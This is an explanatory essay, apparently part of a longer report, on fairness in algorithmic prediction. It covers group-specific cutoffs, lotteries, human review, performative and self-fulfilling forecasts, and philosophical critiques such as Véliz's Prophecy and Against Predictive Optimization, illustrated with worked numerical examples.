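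Setting a separate cutoff for each group changes who gets the loan or the place without changing the predictions. In the lending example, the lender accepted 13 percent of group A and 6 percent of group B with a cutoff of 60. Lowering group B's cutoff to 57 would make the acceptance rates equal. For every 1,000 people in group B, the lender would accept another 75, of whom about 31 have a quality above 60 and 44 don't. The lender would then find 42 percent of the best applicants in group B instead of 23 percent, compared with 64 percent in group A. The gains go to good applicants whose scores were too low. The lender bears more risk, and some of the 44 may take on a loan they can't repay. If the number of loans is fixed, fewer people in group A get one.

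Hedden defends the algorithm but is open to separate cutoffs for different groups, because they change the decision without changing the prediction. Long supports separate cutoffs where the same error harms one group more than another.

### Declining to predict

An agency could also use only the model's more certain predictions. In Hedden's example, if the algorithm made no prediction for chances between 35 and 65 percent, everyone in room A would still get a prediction and nobody in room B would. In Germany, the job-seeker model of Kern and colleagues put non-Germans in the middle half of predicted risk 23 percentage points more often than Germans. An employment office that made no prediction for that half would therefore leave non-Germans without a prediction more often.

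The accuracy gap can widen among the people who still get a prediction. In this invented example, the model's confidence is high for half of each group.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when confident | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy when uncertain | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy for everyone | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the model predicts only when confident | 95% | 75% |

Predictions improve for both groups, but much more for the majority. The accuracy gap doubles from 10 to 20 points because the model assigns high confidence to patterns that hold for the majority but often fail for the minority. Before adopting a rule that withholds uncertain predictions, an agency should compare how often it would withhold them for each group, as well as the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

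### Human review and lotteries

The uncertain cases usually go to a caseworker, who can ask about a foreign degree that isn't in any register. But models generally predict long-term unemployment much better than caseworkers do, so this policy could leave non-Germans with the less accurate assessment more often than Germans.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 study by Alex Albright of judges who could depart from bail recommendations based on a risk score. They imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In an online experiment described in the CCC report, participants were also more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimates for Black defendants. But the same report cites a simulation in which judges using risk scores produced smaller racial disparities than judges deciding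 without them. Human review is therefore worth having only if the agency records when staff overrule the model, for whom, and whether they were right.

A lottery avoids the reviewer's bias. If 300 applicants have nearly the same predicted risk and there are 100 loans, each could have a one-in-three chance. People just below the old cutoff would gain a chance at a loan, but people just above it would no longer be guaranteed one. The CCC report mentions a proposal to approve everyone with a high enough score and some of the others at random. The lender would lose money on some of the random loans, but it would learn whether the people it normally rejects repay, which could make later scores more accurate for them.

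Lotteries also make it less likely that someone is shut out everywhere. If five lenders use the same score and cutoff, an applicant just below the cutoff is rejected by all five. If each lender instead ran its own lottery that gave such applicants a one-in-three chance of a loan, only 13 percent of them would be rejected by all five.

When being selected is a burden, a lottery spreads the burden evenly. In the invented student-grant example, the agency checked 300 of 1,000 students with a non-European background and 100 of 1,000 others, and found 40 cases of misuse. If it chose 400 students by lottery instead, it would check about 200 in each group, or about 100 fewer students with a non-European background and 100 more of the others. It would find about 24 or 28 cases, depending on which of the two possibilities was true, which is 16 or 12 fewer than before.

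### Doing without the model

An agency can also stop using the model, either because of the gap or because it objects to prediction itself. Who benefits depends on what replaces the model. The Flemish job-seeker model was more accurate overall than a simple rule but had a larger gap in false positive rates, so going back to the rule would narrow the gap but increase the total number of mistakes. A narrower gap could simply mean more errors for everyone else, so the service would have to compare migrants' error rates under the model and the rule to find out whether migrants would be better off. The CCC report cites a company whose résumé-screening algorithm reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates, who would presumably have been worse off if the company had dropped it. Abandoning a model is easier to justify when it selects people for investigation or punishment than when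 it finds people who need help.

Hedden suggests keeping a fair model and addressing the harm through other policies. A city might similarly introduce a congestion charge and cut taxes for low earners instead of exempting them from the charge. An employment office could keep its model and guarantee an interview to everyone who arrived in the country recently. This would help the people the model has the least information about without making predictions worse for anyone, but it would take staff time away from other job seekers. Hedden acknowledges that the people who design a model often have no power to make such changes.

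## Whether accurate prediction is itself a harm

An agency could predict equally well for every group and still face critics who think it shouldn't forecast individual lives at all. They claim that a forecast exposes people to whoever holds it, treats them as types, can bring about what it predicts, and closes off a future that should stay open. A more modest claim is that even an accurate forecast doesn't justify any particular decision. These claims are easy to confuse, but they should be assessed separately because greater accuracy makes some of the problems worse and others milder.

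### Véliz's *Prophecy*

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes most of these claims in her book *Prophecy* (2026), which compares today's computer scientists with oracles and astrologers. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of the book, argues that facts concern only what has already happened, so a statement about the future is an educated guess at best. Forecasting rain doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast about a person can change what others expect of them and what they expect of themselves. Véliz thinks forecasts about people become more accurate "because we are determining what they will do". Her extreme example is jail, where anyone can predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow.

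Véliz objects to forecasts about people, for example in bail and sentencing, but not to all forecasting. A defendant can dispute evidence but, in her view, has no way to argue against a prediction. In a podcast interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she says she checks a weather app every day. She also praises AI that predicts how molecules will interact, because laboratories then test the results.

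The jail example shows that control makes people predictable, but it doesn't follow that predictable people are under someone's control. Researchers who test models on past data make their forecasts after the outcomes have happened, so the forecasts can't have caused them. Using data up to age 9, Cantrell and colleagues could predict fairly well whether a child's parents would be married to each other when the child was 15, though nobody had arranged those marriages to make them predictable. High predictability can still be a bad sign if it reflects social rigidity, but in that case the harm comes from the society rather than the forecast.

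Véliz's point about arguing back is stronger. A researcher can check a model's calibration across many people, but no single outcome can prove that one person's predicted risk was wrong. A rejected borrower can't show that they would have repaid, but they can correct errors in their file and argue that the lender should have ignored some of the facts in it.

Martin Cohen, reviewing Véliz's book in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), doubts her claim that statements about the future are never factual, since it already seems true that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow. He also points out that she relies on statistical regularities herself, such as the tiny share of books that sell in huge numbers. His most practical objection is to her advice to worry less about the future, because people who want to stop a war or protect wildlife have to think about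 what will happen if nobody acts.

### Exposure to whoever holds the forecast

Véliz calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime" in a passage from the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. Organisations that want to predict people's lives have a reason to watch them, and what they learn gives them power. For example, an employer who could buy accurate forecasts of serious illness could turn away applicants who are still healthy. Greater accuracy would then make things worse for people who are going to fall ill, because a less reliable forecast would miss some of them.

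*Wrong side of the tracks* (2014) argues that correct predictions still pose an ethical challenge, even when their users mean well and people have consented to both the use of their data and the forecasts. People who share their data also help a model predict the lives of similar people who refused.

A common remedy for accuracy gaps is to collect more data on people with little credit history. The exposure claim conflicts with this remedy, because a lender could also use what it learns for other purposes.

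### Types and individuals

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has proposed two conditions for treating someone as an individual, neither of which rules out using statistics. First, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how that person has shaped their own life. Second, they must not judge the person's choices in a way that belittles the person's ability to choose for themselves.

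Suppose two models predict whether a 25-year-old will be unemployed at 30. One uses only the parents' schooling and country of birth, and the other also uses the person's own qualifications and jobs. The first model fails Eidelson's first condition because it uses no information about what the person has done. The second comes closer to meeting it and would probably predict better. In the American data that Castro and colleagues used, early work history predicted later employment better than family background did.

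Greater accuracy therefore often reduces this problem, and the people whom models predict badly have the strongest complaint. A lender with a noisy score relies more on the group average. An employment office that knows nothing about an immigrant's work abroad has to base its forecast mostly on other immigrants.

Some philosophers, such as Arneson and Levin, don't think people are morally entitled to this treatment. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) cite both in *People are not coins* and reply that judging people by their group is wrong unless a weightier moral reason justifies it. Stopping a terrorist from setting off a nuclear bomb might be such a reason, but choosing who gets a place on a training course is a much weaker one.

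### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the outcome. This change can make the prediction wrong or self-fulfilling (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

Véliz gives an example from hiring in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast about the book. If most employers use much the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will probably be rejected everywhere. The company that sells the algorithm can then cite the person's unemployment as proof that the algorithm was right.

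In the invented example below, 1,000 applicants compete for 700 jobs, and a scoring tool marks 200 applicants as unemployable. The tool picks them at random, so its score contains no information about them.

| | Employers never see the score | Most employers use the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked applicants who find a job, out of 200 | 140 | 20 |
| Other applicants who find a job, out of 800 | 560 | 680 |
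| Precision: jobless, out of all marked | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The same number of people find work in both columns, but in the second, 120 jobs have gone to unmarked applicants instead of marked ones. An auditor who saw only the second column would conclude that the tool predicts well. To find out whether the scores affected who was hired, the auditor would have to hide the scores of some randomly chosen applicants from employers and see how many of them found work.

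Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that the usual checks can't detect this kind of influence. The accuracy of a performative model $f$ depends on its *performative risk*:

$$\text{performative risk}(f) = \text{E}_{(x,y) \sim D(f)}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big]$$

Here $D(f)$ is the population after people act on the model's predictions. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions for such a population, however the predictions influence outcomes. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that the predictions had no effect on people's lives.

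A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may also have a reason to push people towards extremes. In Perdomo's example, an event happens 1 percentage point more often than predicted if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and 1 point less often if it is higher. If the forecast is 50 percent, the event happens 51 percent of the time and the mean squared error is about 0.25. If the forecast is zero, the event happens 1 percent of the time and the error falls to 0.01. This supports a limited version of Véliz's claim, namely that making people easier to predict is one way to improve accuracy, and that a company that earns money from accuracy may do so.

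Self-fulfilling forecasts can also harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. Because these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, the patients now die even sooner, which raises the model's AUC.

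When an agency uses a forecast to direct effective help, the forecast's accuracy should often fall, because people who find work thanks to that help look like false alarms. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it hasn't changed any outcomes. An agency that replaced its model whenever accuracy fell could therefore discard one that was helping people.

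### An open future

In the interview with McBrien and colleagues, Véliz says it would be a tragedy to know exactly where you will be in a year, because your destiny would be sealed. Models of life outcomes are far less accurate than that. And if the future is unwritten, as Véliz believes, a forecast can't reveal a fixed fate. It can limit someone's future only if they believe it or other people act on it.

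Véliz's example of British legal insurance shows how this can happen. Insurers may pay for a lawsuit only if they think the client has at least a 51 percent chance of winning. Suppose an insurer's forecasts are perfectly calibrated and it turns down 100 clients who each have a 45 percent chance. If none of them can afford to sue without insurance, 45 people who would have won never go to court. Véliz adds that wrongdoers can then avoid being sued by making a lawsuit just slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

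The forecasts in this example are as accurate as anyone could ask for. The harm comes from the insurer's rule, which treats a 45 percent chance of winning as if it were zero. A different rule, such as paying a share of the costs in proportion to that chance, would keep more of these outcomes possible with the same forecasts.

### *Against Predictive Optimization*

A central claim of *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is that accuracy doesn't justify a decision. The paper defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Many credit scores and job-seeker models fit this definition, but a model that predicts crime by neighbourhood doesn't, because it isn't about individuals.

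The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight systems with serious consequences, including COMPAS. They raise seven objections to such systems, listed here with a case for each.

| Objection (Wang and colleagues) | Case |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for risky defendants can make them more likely to reoffend |
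| The outcome in the data may not be the one that matters | A health programme predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs |
| The training data may not match the people the model is used on | Some US districts have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in a bail tool's training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis model, but a later study found 0.63 |
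| Algorithms can't fix unequal performance between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-protection tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People adapt to the score | Ranking kidney patients by expected years gained from a transplant would reward those whose kidneys failed younger |

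Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and that critics should not have to prove that it does harm. They ask for more justification when people have no alternative, and when a system imposes a burden, such as detention, rather than offering an opportunity. They see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday.

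Most of these objections would not apply to a perfectly accurate model, but Véliz would find such a model more alarming than an inaccurate one. Two objections would remain, because the model might be designed to predict the wrong outcome and the agency might make a bad decision based on a correct prediction. In one hospital dataset, patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted because doctors more often sent them to intensive care. If a hospital gave these patients less care because a model correctly predicted that they were at lower risk, it would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

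Help can also go to the wrong people. Wang and colleagues describe a student with a high predicted risk of dropping out who is simply planning to move to another city. Extra tutoring would do more for a lower-risk student who is struggling with the work.

### The case for predicting

An employment office that gives up its model still has to decide whom to help. A caseworker who judges which clients will manage alone is also making predictions, usually without recording them in a form anyone can check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Fixed rules have problems too, because officials rarely test them and interest groups can get their members added to the list of people who qualify.

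Inaccurate judgements also wrong people. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) considers a disease that a test predicts perfectly but that is more common in one group than in another. A rule requiring the same share of positive results in both groups would give at least one person a wrong diagnosis, and that person might miss a cure they needed. The paper argues that this person has a moral claim against the rule. The argument applies equally to an agency that gives up accurate forecasts out of respect for people's open futures.

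Defenders of prediction argue that its purpose is often to influence outcomes. Perdomo calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since people predict disease in order to cure it. Under Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' formula, even a typical model can find more than twice as many of the worst-off people as a lottery would.

The best-known evidence for letting models inform serious decisions comes from bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) simulated bail decisions in New York. It estimated that following a model's ranking could cut misconduct after release, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 percent without increasing misconduct. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the estimates rely partly on comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The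 simulation also assumes that judges follow the model, which real judges may not do.

Kleinberg and other colleagues have also argued that some policy problems need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella won't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no such problem in real policy. Jailing or releasing a defendant, for example, can change what that person does later. They also cite evidence that COMPAS predicts no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

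These are strong arguments against replacing a model with unexamined human judgement, but they don't show that any particular model helps. Wisconsin's early-warning system made reasonably good predictions but had little or no measurable effect on graduation. To justify a system, an agency needs evidence, ideally from a randomised trial, that using the forecasts improves people's outcomes.

### Help and suspicion

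The same accuracy gap has different consequences depending on whether an agency uses a model to find people who need help or people who have broken the rules. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, including 200 people the agency is looking for. The agency uses the model to select 200 people from each group, and this identifies 70 percent of the people it is looking for in the more predictable group and 40 percent in the less predictable one.

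| Use and group | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected | Missed | Who is worse off because of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help, more predictable group | 140 | 60 | 60 | 60 people who need support and don't get it |
| Help, less predictable group | 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 people who need support and don't get it |
| Suspicion, more predictable group | 140 | 60 | 60 | 60 honest people under investigation |
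| Suspicion, less predictable group | 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 honest people under investigation |

In the less predictable group, people who need help and honest people both face twice the risk of an error that harms them. The rule-breakers whom the agency misses benefit from low predictability. If the agency chose 200 people by lottery instead, it would on average find 40 of the people it was looking for and wrongly select 160. Both groups therefore do better with the model than with a lottery of the same size, but honest people would do better still if the agency investigated nobody.

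The result for suspicion can reverse if the agency uses the same cutoff for everyone instead of selecting equal numbers. Suppose the scores in the earlier lending example measured rule-breaking, and the rule-breakers were the people whose true scores were above 60. With a cutoff of 60, an agency that allowed for the noise would investigate about 3.5 percent of honest people in the more predictable group and 2.4 percent in the less predictable one. The second rate is lower because noisy evidence seldom pushes an estimate that high. An agency that took the scores at face value would investigate a larger share of honest people in the less predictable group. The Flemish model's higher rate of false alarms for migrants could have a similar cause, although nobody has tested this.

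When predictions decide who gets help, a single high cutoff makes things worse for the less predictable group, as it did for good borrowers in the lending example. If the outcomes of immigrants' children are harder to predict because registers lack information about their parents, these children have good reason to want a support service to predict their outcomes better, but less reason to want fraud investigators to have the same data.

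Being correctly identified is sometimes itself the harm. If an employer used the model in the table to reject people who will fall ill, 140 people in the more predictable group would be denied a job because of an accurate forecast, compared with 80 in the less predictable group. The exposure claim is most convincing in cases like this, because these people have done nothing wrong and have a legitimate interest in not being identified.

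### When no decision follows

A forecast can do harm even if no formal decision is based on it, as long as someone learns of it. A pupil who hears that they will probably fail may stop trying, and a teacher who hears it may stop calling on them. A stored forecast is also a risk even if nobody uses it today, because a later owner of the data may use it.

Research is the clearest case of prediction that leads to no decision. Cantrell and colleagues predicted outcomes including how often teenagers had sold drugs. A university ethics board approved the study, but the researchers write that predicting individuals' lives raises questions beyond compliance with regulations, and they set out a framework for excluding outcomes on ethical grounds. In Lundberg and colleagues' follow-up study, the interviewers didn't know what the model had predicted for each child, so the predictions couldn't influence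 how they treated the families.

If researchers use forecasts only to calculate a group's average error and then delete them, the forecasts can't expose anyone or become self-fulfilling. Eidelson's conditions apply to judgements about individuals, and the researchers have made none, so it's hard to see which individual has been wronged. But the published result can still affect people. For example, an employer who reads that models predict the careers of immigrants' children less accurately might think hiring them is risky, even though the study contains no forecast about any applicant.
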